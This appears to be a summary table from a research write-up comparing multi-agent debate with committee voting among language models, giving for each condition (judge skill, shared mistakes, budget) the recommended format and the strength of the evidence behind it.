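| One answer is usually right from the start | Committee | Experimental: it beat debate for every model in *M3MAD-Bench* |
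| Two live answers and an evenly unreliable vote | Debate | Plausible: split votes in *L-MAD* were no better than chance |
| Three or more live answers | Committee | Theoretical: one debate can leave out the right answer |
| Evidence that the judge can check | Debate | Theoretical; experiments show a gain over a consultant, not over a committee |
| Only persuasive claims, with nothing to check | Committee | Plausible: cheap talk can leave the judge no wiser |
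| A skilled judge who checks the arguments | Debate | Plausible: such judges gain from a critic, but no test has compared them with a committee |
| A judge who is easily swayed | Committee | Experimental, with two agents: changing the judge moved debate's score by 23 points |
| Members who make different mistakes | Committee | Theoretical, with experimental support: mixed groups in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* corrected 64% of wrong majorities, compared with 43% for copies of one model |
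| Members who share a mistake | Debate, if the judge does not share it | Plausible: one side has to argue for another answer |
| A small budget | Neither | Experimental: one strong model or a vote often does as well for less |
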